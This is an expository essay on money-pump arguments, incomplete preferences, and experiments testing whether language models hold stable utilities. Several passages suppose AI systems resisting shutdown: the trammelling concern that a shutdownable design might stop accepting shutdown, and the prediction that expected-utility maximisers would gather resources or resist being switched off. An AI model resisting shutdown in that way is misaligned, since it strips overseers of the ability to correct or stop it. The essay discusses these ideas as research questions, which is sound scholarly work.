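| Utilities if patients matter more | 5 | 4 | 10 |

Someone offers to exchange her orchestra job for the nursing job, and then the nursing job for the orchestra job at the lower salary. She may accept both trades, because she never prefers the job she has to the one offered. The first trade is an improvement by the second row and the second by the first row, but together they leave her worse off by both rows.

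But she doesn't have to accept. If she tossed a coin over each offer, she would lose the $500 only one time in four. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the exploiter may end up just exchanging one job for the other. He argues that a cautious woman would refuse the first trade, because it might lead to A−, which is worse than what she has, and can't lead to anything she prefers. He then designs a series of offers that exploits this caution.

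| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | orchestra, $500 less | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | orchestra, $1,000 less | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | nursing | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | nursing, $500 less | she keeps the orchestra job at full salary |

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since she can't rank the two jobs. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up as a nurse on the lower salary, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to nursing at the full salary, so she would accept the third offer. That makes the second offer a choice between nursing and the orchestra at $1,000 less, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $1,000 and can't get her anything better than the orchestra at $500 less. So she accepts it and loses $500 a year, although she could have kept the same job without that loss by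 refusing all four offers.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley answers that she can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already passed up. If she has given up the orchestra job for nursing, she won't go back to the orchestra for $500 less. In the longer series, she can safely refuse the first three offers, because she will refuse nursing at the lower salary after turning it down at full salary, and so keep her original job.

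The policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it did. Then she has passed up A, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A, but the only alternative is Y, which she likes even less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. So passing up A left her with only worse options, and she wouldn't have done that if she had looked ahead.

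Gustafsson considers a similar policy of sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, and he doesn't think rationality requires it. At the fourth offer, nursing at full salary is no longer available. He regards it as a sunk cost and thinks only the options still open should matter to her. If she doesn't prefer the orchestra to nursing at the lower salary, he thinks it isn't irrational for her to take the nursing job.

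This is a reasonable point about what rationality requires, but it does little to support the prediction about AI. Even if it would not be irrational for a machine to drop the policy, engineers could build the policy in, or training could produce it. The machine would then avoid these losses without ever ranking the two jobs.

The policy does not help Mr. S. At the last offer he strictly prefers the assistant post, so he could turn it down only by acting against his preferences. An agent with preferential gaps can escape the money pump for completeness, and therefore also the arguments that assume completeness. But agents with circular preferences can still be exploited, as can the woman with the chance of $3 million, whose case doesn't depend on completeness.

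### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen worked out a formal version of the policy in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, the agent first sets aside every plan that it now likes less than another available plan. It then chooses any remaining plan that wasn't worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The order of these steps matters when something unexpected happens. Suppose the woman leaves the orchestra for the hospital, the hospital closes, and the orchestra offers to take her back for $500 less. Thornley's policy, taken literally, would forbid her to accept, because she has already passed up the orchestra at full salary. Under Petersen's rule, she first compares the offer with unemployment, and accepts.

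Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never have to accept a sure loss, and never end up with one by choosing freely among options they can't rank. They also never miss a sure gain. The proofs cover both agents that pick the best-looking plan afresh at each step and agents that work backwards from the end. The proofs also allow for chance events, but for agents that pick afresh, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

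The proofs require only that the agent have no cycle of preferences that contains a strict preference. So if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it doesn't strictly prefer C to A. This coherence condition is weaker than transitivity, and much weaker than the axioms of expected utility theory. The woman with two possible careers satisfies it, but Mr. S. doesn't.

John Wentworth and David Lorell had defended the opposite conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had once described an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or anchovy, and so never trades one for the other. He had seen nothing wrong with such an agent, but he came to think that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, one that leaves the agent worse off than another it could have followed.

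The two rows of utilities can illustrate missed gains. On Monday the woman is offered a change that is 10 better by the music row and 1 worse by the patients row. On Tuesday she is offered one that is 1 worse by the music row and 10 better by the patients row. If she keeps what she has whenever the rows disagree, she refuses both changes, though accepting both would have left her 9 better off by each row. On Petersen's rule she wouldn't refuse both, as long as she knew on Monday what Tuesday would bring. But if Tuesday's offer comes as a surprise, it is too late to accept Monday's. Someone who weighed music and patients equally would have accepted both offers without any foresight, because each is 9 better on balance. Complete preferences therefore have an advantage even when nobody is trying to exploit her.

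### Hay, water and an off switch

The policy may also have a subtler drawback. As the woman passes up more options, she has less freedom left and may end up choosing exactly as someone with complete preferences would. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters to him because he was defending Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that let people shut them down, which depends on preferential gaps. If the policy filled those gaps in practice, the system would be safe from exploitation but might no longer accept being shut down.

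Petersen's reply uses the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach. But it could have set off towards the other, so its preferences haven't changed. For agents that don't know which options they will meet, he proves limits on how far the gaps in their preferences can close. If no new options appear, none of the gaps close. If new ones do appear, the number of options that the agent can't rank against one another permanently limits how far the gaps can close.

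A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal merely "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent settles everything when it picks its plan. Petersen is right that picking a plan isn't the same as preferring it, and the difference shows up if we run the case many times, since the mule may sometimes pick the hay and sometimes the water. But someone who watches a single long run may be unable to tell the agent from a maximiser. This matters for a system that makes one plan and carries it out over years, because people would have to live with the results of that one run.

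### How strong the pressure is

Even where a money pump works, an agent may never meet one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Katja Grace, lists the conditions under which the threat of loss would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hidden in the relations among many preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must see them as losses, and not conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences. Grace thinks agents are generally pushed towards coherence, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

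People seem to manage without full coherence. Gustafsson mentions evidence that they don't let anyone pump money out of them indefinitely. He takes this to support his arguments, because someone who revises her preferences to avoid a pump has learned from it. But a person who notices that she is losing money could also stop trading with that exploiter and keep her preferences.

Complying with the axioms also uses resources. The philosopher Adam Bales concluded in "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (2023) that the simple argument from exploitation to expected utility fails. Whether a system should fix an inconsistency depends on how much it loses from the inconsistency and how much it would have to spend to fix it. A system that loses $25 a year has little reason to spend $1,000 on computing to find out why. Levine considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing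 power, both to update beliefs exactly and to compare every possible course of events. Maximising expected utility can be intractable, as in the case of the host with the quarrelling guests, and an agent that tried to do it exactly might lose far more than an exploiter could take.

Levine also mentions a more direct source of pressure, reinforcement learning, which engineers use to train many AI agents. It scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, which gives the training an explicit objective. But he adds that the trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

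Training may also push systems towards completeness, even without the threat of exploitation. Developers often collect people's judgements by showing them two alternatives and asking which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises this practice because people can't answer that the two are incomparable. Forcing them to choose can make a fully rational person look less than rational, and the system learns from data that record a preference even where people found the alternatives incomparable. If AI systems turn out to have complete preferences, this method of collecting judgements may be a bigger cause than money pumps.

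### Ronnie's revolver

Barrington describes agents that would not serve their purpose if they obeyed the axioms. He wants AI systems to have absolute prohibitions, such as a rule against killing that no benefit can outweigh. Any action carries some risk of killing someone, so he lets the system ignore the prohibition when the risk is small enough.

Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If any other chamber comes up, firing will only frighten her. Suppose a 1 per cent risk of killing is small enough to ignore. Then Ronnie should fire, for the sake of the many who might die. But if he knew the chamber was loaded, he shouldn't fire, because nothing justifies killing. If he knew it was empty, he shouldn't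 fire either, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. He therefore violates Savage's sure-thing principle.

Someone could presumably charge Ronnie a fee for *not* telling him which chamber has come up, since he wouldn't fire if he knew. He would then be like the woman who pays to avoid the offer of a million dollars. Barrington would answer that such an agent isn't worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't judge its acts only by their outcomes. To save the fee and still protect the others, Ronnie would have to find out that the chamber was loaded and fire anyway, which his duty forbids.

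Barrington also denies that experience would teach such a system to drop its prohibitions. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Developers could penalise the system for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The system would then never benefit from breaking the rule, and would have nothing to gain by becoming a maximiser of good outcomes. This is convincing up to a point, but the developers are still training the system to get as much reward as possible. Someone could say that it maximises expected utility after all, with a utility function that counts reckless prescriptions as bad in themselves.

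### A utility function for every history

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in general form in 2018. Whatever an agent does, we can give it a utility function that ranks the history in which it does exactly that above every other. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches is then maximising expected utility perfectly, and so is Mr. S. as he goes round his circle. If utilities may attach to whole histories, a prediction that advanced systems will maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour and gives us no reason to expect them to pursue goals, gather resources or resist being shut down.

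Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make both criticisms in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024). They argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't tell us which preferences are acceptable. A system could satisfy every axiom and still have appalling preferences, or pointless ones such as a preference for twitching.

Grace accepts Shah's logic but doubts that it describes what would happen to real systems. She thinks an AI system with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things, such as money, points or clicks. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably become a shrewder version of itself rather than a system that wants one exact sequence of movements. She also thinks the more coherent system will pursue its goals more forcefully because it will waste less. She compares an incoherent agent to a company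 that keeps rotating three chief executives with different plans, so that it expands into textiles one week and cuts everything outside its main business the next.

Her reply makes the prediction informative again, but it rests on a guess, which no theorem supports, about where systems start and how they change. Those changes also needn't lead all the way to expected utility. One of Grace's examples is a creature that is indifferent to trading a red ball for any number of blue ones between ten and fifteen. It could buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones, sell it for ten, and lose five each time. Grace expects such a creature to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. But it could stop the losses just as well by remembering that it gave up fifteen blue balls for the red one and refusing to sell for less.

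## Whether language models' choices reveal stable preferences, from 2024

Grace assumed that AI systems will start out with something like preferences. Philosophers disagree about whether today's best-known systems, large language models, have any. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then adjust it to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly.

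### Dispositions and intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that having beliefs and desires requires internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A second program could then determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

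A state that tracks the board is a belief only if it also helps to guide action. On views like Davidson's and Dennett's, for a model to have beliefs and desires, its behaviour must be organised enough for them to explain it. There is some evidence of such organisation. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that when an early version of ChatGPT divided money with a partner, it offered a larger share if it had already played the partner's role. More recent systems can write a program over many steps, test it and revise their plan when a test fails. But the user sets their goal, and each session usually begins with no memory of earlier ones. A small change in the wording of a request can also greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

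Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poem another is writing. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. The second reply needs an independent account of what pleases people, since almost any answer might please somebody. They conclude that the evidence does not settle the matter.

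Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, are more sceptical. They argue that if a woman says a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They think that models can't have such intentions. The software that divides text into tokens relies on how often strings of characters occur, and it gives "bat" the same code in both senses. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. The software also draws each token partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce inconsistent answers, whereas a person who hesitates between two wordings is usually choosing between ways of saying the same thing.

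The argument about codes is weaker than it looks. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that "bat" starts out with one code, but each layer of the model updates it in light of the surrounding words. In response to the argument about training, they say that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict what people write about it. The randomness is a more serious problem. But people's choices also vary, as Davidson and Marschak stressed, and this doesn't show that they have no preferences. The important question, which experiments can investigate, is whether a model's answers vary around a stable ranking.

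Even if the outputs had no meaning, they could still be evidence of preferences, as a rat's choice between two sugar solutions is. But the rat gets to drink the solution it chooses. When a model outputs "A", this usually doesn't bring about the outcome printed next to "A", so the experimenter has to assume that "A" stands for that outcome.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" would be counted as indifferent.

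They then fitted utilities with a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and that the model chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. If the utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

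P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the model should choose the parrot 76 per cent of the time. A computer looks for the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and the researchers check whether these predict choices they left out.

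The method doesn't require comparing every pair of items. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a simpler version that sets every variance to 1 and fits 500 items from 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the possible pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and that utilities described their choices better. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and checked for circular preferences. The largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent of sets, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models grow.

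They treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but indifference satisfies completeness too, and the prompt didn't allow a model to say that it couldn't compare the outcomes.

The researchers found few cycles, but they sampled the sets at random, whereas Tversky chose gambles he expected to produce cycles. Many of the 500 outcomes probably differ so much that any consistent way of comparing them would give the same answer.

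The largest models do well on the transitivity that the approximate version of the constitutive thesis requires, and smaller ones do worse. Transitivity can't be enough for agency, because a spreadsheet that prints the larger of two numbers never produces a cycle. A defender of the strict version could treat the models' remaining cycles as noise around a perfect ranking, as the statistical method does. On the idealisation view, the utilities are a convenient summary, and a few more or fewer cycles wouldn't decide whether a model was an agent.

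Researchers can also look for a model's utilities in the scores it gives candidate tokens before it outputs one. A setting called temperature determines how strongly the scores affect the random choice among the tokens. If "A" scores 1 point more than "B", the model chooses "A" over "B" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly how a standard economic theory describes choice, with the scores as utilities. The description fits any such model on any single menu, so unless the scores stay consistent when the menu changes, it is about as informative as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

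Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models menus of investments. A menu might include one investment with an expected return of 5 per cent and low risk, and another with 12 per cent and higher risk. The models' choices were transitive or nearly so, and every model was risk-averse. But moving an investment elsewhere on the menu could change its score, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. These changes affected the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. The results are good evidence that the models have a stable ranking of investments, but weaker evidence that they have stable utilities.

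### A ranking that predicts choices but not effort

If people can win money for a charity by writing a good essay, we expect them to try harder for a charity they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this link in seven language models. They first fitted utilities in four domains. One covered government policies, and the other three covered saving lives in different countries, religions and animal species. For each model and domain, a single ranking predicted at least 88.9 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, with an average of 94.4 per cent.

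Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. In the prompt, they told the model about a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Depending on the version of the prompt, this outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better, without seeing what the prompts had promised. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice.

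| Change to the prompt | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranks highly | an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well | no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, since its margin of error runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent.

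The models may still have desired the outcomes they ranked highly. As with the early gambling experiments, we would also need to know what the models believed, since a person who thought the sponsor was fictional wouldn't try harder either. The harmful causes count somewhat against this explanation, because they were just as fictional and still made the work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the topic. The models may also work equally hard whatever they prefer, as a conscientious translator does for clients she likes and clients she doesn't. The rankings may also influence other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations, though the effects on the quality of their work were mixed or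 absent.

The strict and approximate versions of the thesis both require attitudes to fit action as well as one another. Their defenders would have to say that the models don't want what they rank highly, don't believe in the sponsor, or aren't agents with respect to these outcomes. The result is also a problem for the idealisation view, which can accept incoherent rankings but still requires the desires to explain something. So far, these rankings mostly predict more answers to the same kind of question.

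### Several rankings at once

Researchers usually fit utilities by assuming a single ranking with some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven models that anyone can download. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and they asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

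If each item has a fixed score and the same kind of independent noise affects them all, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that Bob's adviser violated. He fell short of it by 20 percentage points, because he chose A over C 70 per cent of the time instead of at least 90. Chawla and colleagues measured the same shortfall in the models' choices. In nearly every case, the average shortfall was larger than noise around one ranking could explain, and the violations persisted when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

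This doesn't quite refute the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 9. Their formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 92 per cent of the time but A over C only 74 per cent, because C's utility varies so much. That violates the strong condition even though there is only one ranking. But no choice of variances can produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, since the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time.

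Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several rankings, as Jim's adviser did, and that different rankings may govern different answers. Their mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. They also estimated how many rankings each model needed, using a measure that equals 2 when two rankings each govern half the answers. In the runaway car case, the estimates ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

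They take this to show that models have plural preferences, but fitting one model's responses about half-lives also took about 4.5 rankings. Half-lives are a matter of fact, so these rankings look more like confused beliefs than competing values. Gemma 4's choices about the car violated transitivity even though the fitted mixture had only one ranking, so something other than multiple rankings must explain the violations.

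A defender of the strict version might welcome the mixture, because every ranking in it is perfectly coherent. She would still need a reason to think that a ranking actually governs the model's answers, since Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* one does. A defender of the approximate version would have to decide whether to measure each ranking separately or their combined effect. On the idealisation view, a single utility function is a simplification that fits these models badly, and researchers should use a better simplification.

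### Seven moral principles

Experimenters can estimate how likely a person is to choose something only by asking repeatedly. With some language models, they can read the probability directly, before the model produces an answer. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They asked which of two actions was morally worse, where each action violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They used six groups of seven actions, ranging from the most serious to the least, and each group made 21 pairs. They presented each group to each model in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices.

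| What the probabilities must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 (60%) |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 (13%) |
| Any mixture of rankings | 13 (22%) |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six.

These results show more structure than the percentages suggest. A model choosing at random between each pair would have about one chance in 400 of producing a ranking of all seven. The mixture test is also very strict for a model whose choices rarely vary. A model that chose A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time, and A over C 97 per cent, would break the triangle inequality (0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, above the limit of 1), even though it follows one ranking almost perfectly. Still, most of the sets don't fit the kind of mixture Chawla and colleagues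 proposed.

The effect of order is more damaging. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping which action came first changed the ranking or the violations of it. In one group, the swap moved Grok's ranking of the violation of physical care from worst of the seven to second least bad.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets. Four of the five models now passed both the first test and the mixture test, and their rankings were almost the same. But for three of the models, the combined ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Pooling had made inconsistent choices look orderly, which is the opposite of what happened when Jim pooled a consistent adviser's choices and made her look circular. Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders, so some of the coherence they found may come from averaging.

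Wasson and colleagues had their five models answer without reasoning first. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reasoned before answering met these conditions more often. Wasson and colleagues might therefore have found more coherence if they had let their models reason, though they couldn't then have read the probabilities in the same way.

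They hold that if no ranking fits a model's choices, we have no grounds for saying that it weighs moral values at all. This is a strict constitutive thesis about weighing, and Tversky's fourth subject is a counterexample, because his cycles came from the way he weighed prizes against odds. So the sets that failed don't show that the models weighed nothing. The effect of order is better evidence that they weighed nothing, since which action comes first has no bearing on which is worse. A defender of the approximate version of the thesis could accept that GPT-5.2 comes fairly close to having moral preferences but doubt that the others do. Someone who holds the idealisation view could tolerate the cycles, but would still have trouble saying what Grok prefers when its answer depends on the order of the actions in the question.

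### Errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report that language models become more "incoherent" the longer they reason. They run a model many times on the same task and split its average error into squared bias, which measures how far its typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It doesn't measure whether the model violates the axioms of expected utility.

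| Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A model can therefore improve while its error-incoherence score gets worse. If the model in the second row reduced its squared bias to 1 and its variance to 2, its error would fall from 8 to 3, but its error-incoherence would rise from one half to two thirds.

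Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting. Larger Qwen3 models showed less error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to show more on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect the failures of very capable systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

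Mr. S. would show no variance if he made the same three circular choices every time. A woman who thinks two answers equally likely and picks one at random has perfectly coherent credences, but her answers vary a lot. So the result doesn't count against the strict version, and it counts against the approximate version only if that version also requires people to act consistently over time. The idealisation view treats these errors like any other slips. The result does bear on the prediction that advanced systems will become single-minded maximisers, because one wrong goal poorly explains errors that change from run to run. But it concerns only the errors made on the tasks, and a system could pursue a goal steadily in everything it got right.

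### Model, character or conversation

Most of these experiments combine answers from many separate conversations, so they assess the model as a whole. If each session instead creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, an agent that makes only one choice can't have shown a cycle, and the strict version would hold, but only trivially. Zhou and Ackerman measured preferences in some conversations and effort in others, so no single agent would have failed to act on a preference it had stated. They could test whether one does by asking for the preferences and the essay in the same conversation.

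There is a good reason to assess the model, however. In Davidson's experiments, choosing changed people's later choices, but researchers can ask a language model each question in a new conversation, so no answer affects the next. The 21 probabilities in each of Wasson and colleagues' sets are therefore dispositions of one system at one moment, which nobody has been able to measure so directly in people. If they form a cycle, the explanation can't be that the model's preferences changed between questions.

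The agent might also be the character that a model plays. Tak and colleagues told a small Qwen3 model to respond as if it felt a certain emotion. Without this instruction, the model chose between a gamble and a sure sum almost exactly by expected value. The frightened character hardly ever gambled, and the angry one gambled even when the sure sum was worth more. Emotional prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only modestly. Each character, treated as an agent, therefore has fairly coherent preferences, but these preferences conflict if they all belong to the model.

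In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same problem about intentions. When a model plays a deceptive character, they find it unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is only following instructions in a story. They also argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model seems to believe, so a model that contradicts what it said in another conversation may have been honest both times.

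A human actor still has his own preferences offstage, but it is harder to say what a language model prefers when it isn't playing a character, because developers train it to act as a helpful assistant, and that assistant may be one more character. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted could belong to the assistant rather than the model. Dennett could say that we should attribute beliefs and desires to whichever of these lets us predict the most, and that the answer may depend on what we want to predict. Someone talking to the frightened character can best predict its next choice from that character's preferences. A developer who wants to know how the model will behave with millions of users, who will have it play many different characters, needs to know how its choices change from one character to another.
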